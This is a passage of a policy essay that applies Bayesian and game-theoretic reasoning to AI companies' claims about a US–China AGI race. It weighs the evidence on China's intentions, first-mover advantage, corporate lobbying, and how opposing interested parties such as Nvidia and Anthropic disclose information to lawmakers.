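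The best public evidence on whether China's government is trying to build AGI is in Chinese plans and purchasing decisions, and most of it suggests that it is not. The main plans emphasise using AI in industry and public services, and in 2026 Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips that it could legally have let in. Rendall and colleagues add that there is nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, although Chinese authorities have reportedly told leading researchers to avoid travelling to America.

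Published plans are weaker evidence than they look, because a government with a secret AGI programme might leave AGI out of them. Suppose such a government would omit it half the time, and a government with no interest in AGI would omit it 90% of the time. Someone who started with a 50% probability that China is seeking AGI should then lower it to about 36%. Turning away chips is probably better evidence, since it slows Chinese AI companies down.

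Some hawks treat Beijing's silence as a reason for more alarm, but silence can be compatible with a secret programme without being evidence for one. Under Bayes' rule, anyone who thinks silence makes a secret programme more likely must also think an open announcement would make a programme less likely, which is absurd.

The claim that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage rests on argument, because nobody has observed it happen. Many of the advocates whom Amadori and colleagues cite have a stake in AI, including Amodei, Schmidt, Wang and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how a leading AI project might gain a decisive advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the idea can't have begun as a sales pitch for either company.

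AI companies did find a commercial use for the race narrative. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote from a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction looks poor so far, since several companies are still close together at the end of 2026. Graylin notes that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. But the most popular model isn't necessarily the most capable, and leads might last longer once AI does most AI research.

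Outside experts are divided. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Such acceleration would help a leader pull ahead, but rivals might still catch up. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligent attacker, while others expect spies to erase any lead. The claim is therefore possible but unproved, and it is too uncertain to be the main argument for public money.

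**Washington should therefore grant the subsidy or exemption.** This claim has to be judged one measure at a time, with evidence about what would happen without each. A builder that has already raised the money for a data centre has a weak case for a tax credit, while one that has waited years for a grid connection has a stronger case for faster permits. Independent evidence can come from permit records, company accounts and court rulings. Self-interest matters most at this step of the argument because the company that benefits has often written the request.

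A company's conduct can show how much a law threatens it. In March 2025, OpenAI complained that hundreds of state AI bills were helping China. In May 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill that would require AI companies to publish safety reports. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that similar laws in several big states would in effect create a national standard. OpenAI already faced similar laws in California and New York, so the Illinois bill would add little to its burden. Still, its support suggests that it did not expect laws of this kind to make America lose the race.

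### How heavily to discount

People who discount the race narrative heavily can point to earlier false alarms, such as the bomber and missile gaps, and to unsupported claims, such as Altman's about a Chinese Manhattan Project and Wang's about a tenfold spending gap. If people make such warnings whether or not they are true, the warnings have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which makes them almost no evidence of a race. The hardest claims to check, about Beijing's intentions and a permanent victory, also do the most to make a subsidy seem urgent. A false alarm could also do harm if it led China to start racing.

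The best argument against dismissing people with a financial interest is that they are sometimes right before anyone else. Schmidt said in 2021 that America was ahead in AI but China was catching up. Although he had investments to protect, he was right, and many academics still thought China was too far behind to be much of a threat. A senator who ignored everyone with a financial interest would have been badly surprised by DeepSeek in January 2025.

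Critics can also use motives to avoid the harder question of whether China is seeking AGI. They can fill a long article with donations and job changes because American lobbying records are easy to find, while evidence about Beijing's intentions is scarce and mostly in Chinese. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is better than most because he also examines what China's government has published and spent.

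Self-interest is a good reason to heavily discount unsupported assertions about secret Chinese programmes, permanent victory and the need for a particular subsidy. But it makes no sense to discount the claim that Chinese models are close to American ones, because anyone can test the models.

### When both sides have something to sell

Many people hope that speakers with opposite interests will expose each other's errors. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that this belief is a reason for having a free press and courts with opposing lawyers. Nvidia and Anthropic seem to provide a similar check on each other's claims about chip exports, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop those sales.

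A senator can't settle the question by discounting both companies' claims equally. If Nvidia's claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of exports and Anthropic's has the same ratio against them, the two cancel out and leave her view unchanged. If one company deserves a larger discount, she needs to know how much larger, and nobody has measured that.

Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to inform a decision maker who is unsophisticated or knows little about the subject. Competition helps more when, whatever the truth is, at least one party gains from revealing it. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about exports, but both benefit if officials think AI is vital to national power, so neither has much reason to produce evidence that it isn't.

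Opposing speakers may even reveal less than one would alone. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) analyses speakers who cannot lie but can withhold evidence. Suppose Nvidia has data on how well Huawei's chips perform, and publishing the data would help a competitor. If Nvidia is the only witness and stays silent, officials will suspect that the data are bad for its case. When the data are moderately good, this suspicion hurts its case more than the truth would, so Nvidia may publish even though doing so helps a competitor.

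If Anthropic is also going to testify, Nvidia can expect Anthropic's evidence to move officials closer to the truth anyway. Nvidia therefore gains less from publishing its own data and is more likely to withhold it. Anthropic can reason the same way. Kartik and colleagues show that a decision maker can be worse off with two speakers than with one, even when the speakers want opposite things.

The result reverses when withholding evidence is more burdensome than disclosing it. Each speaker then discloses more because the other is present. Congress could apply this by requiring companies that testify about China to hand over the relevant data, in confidence where necessary, and fining those that withhold it.
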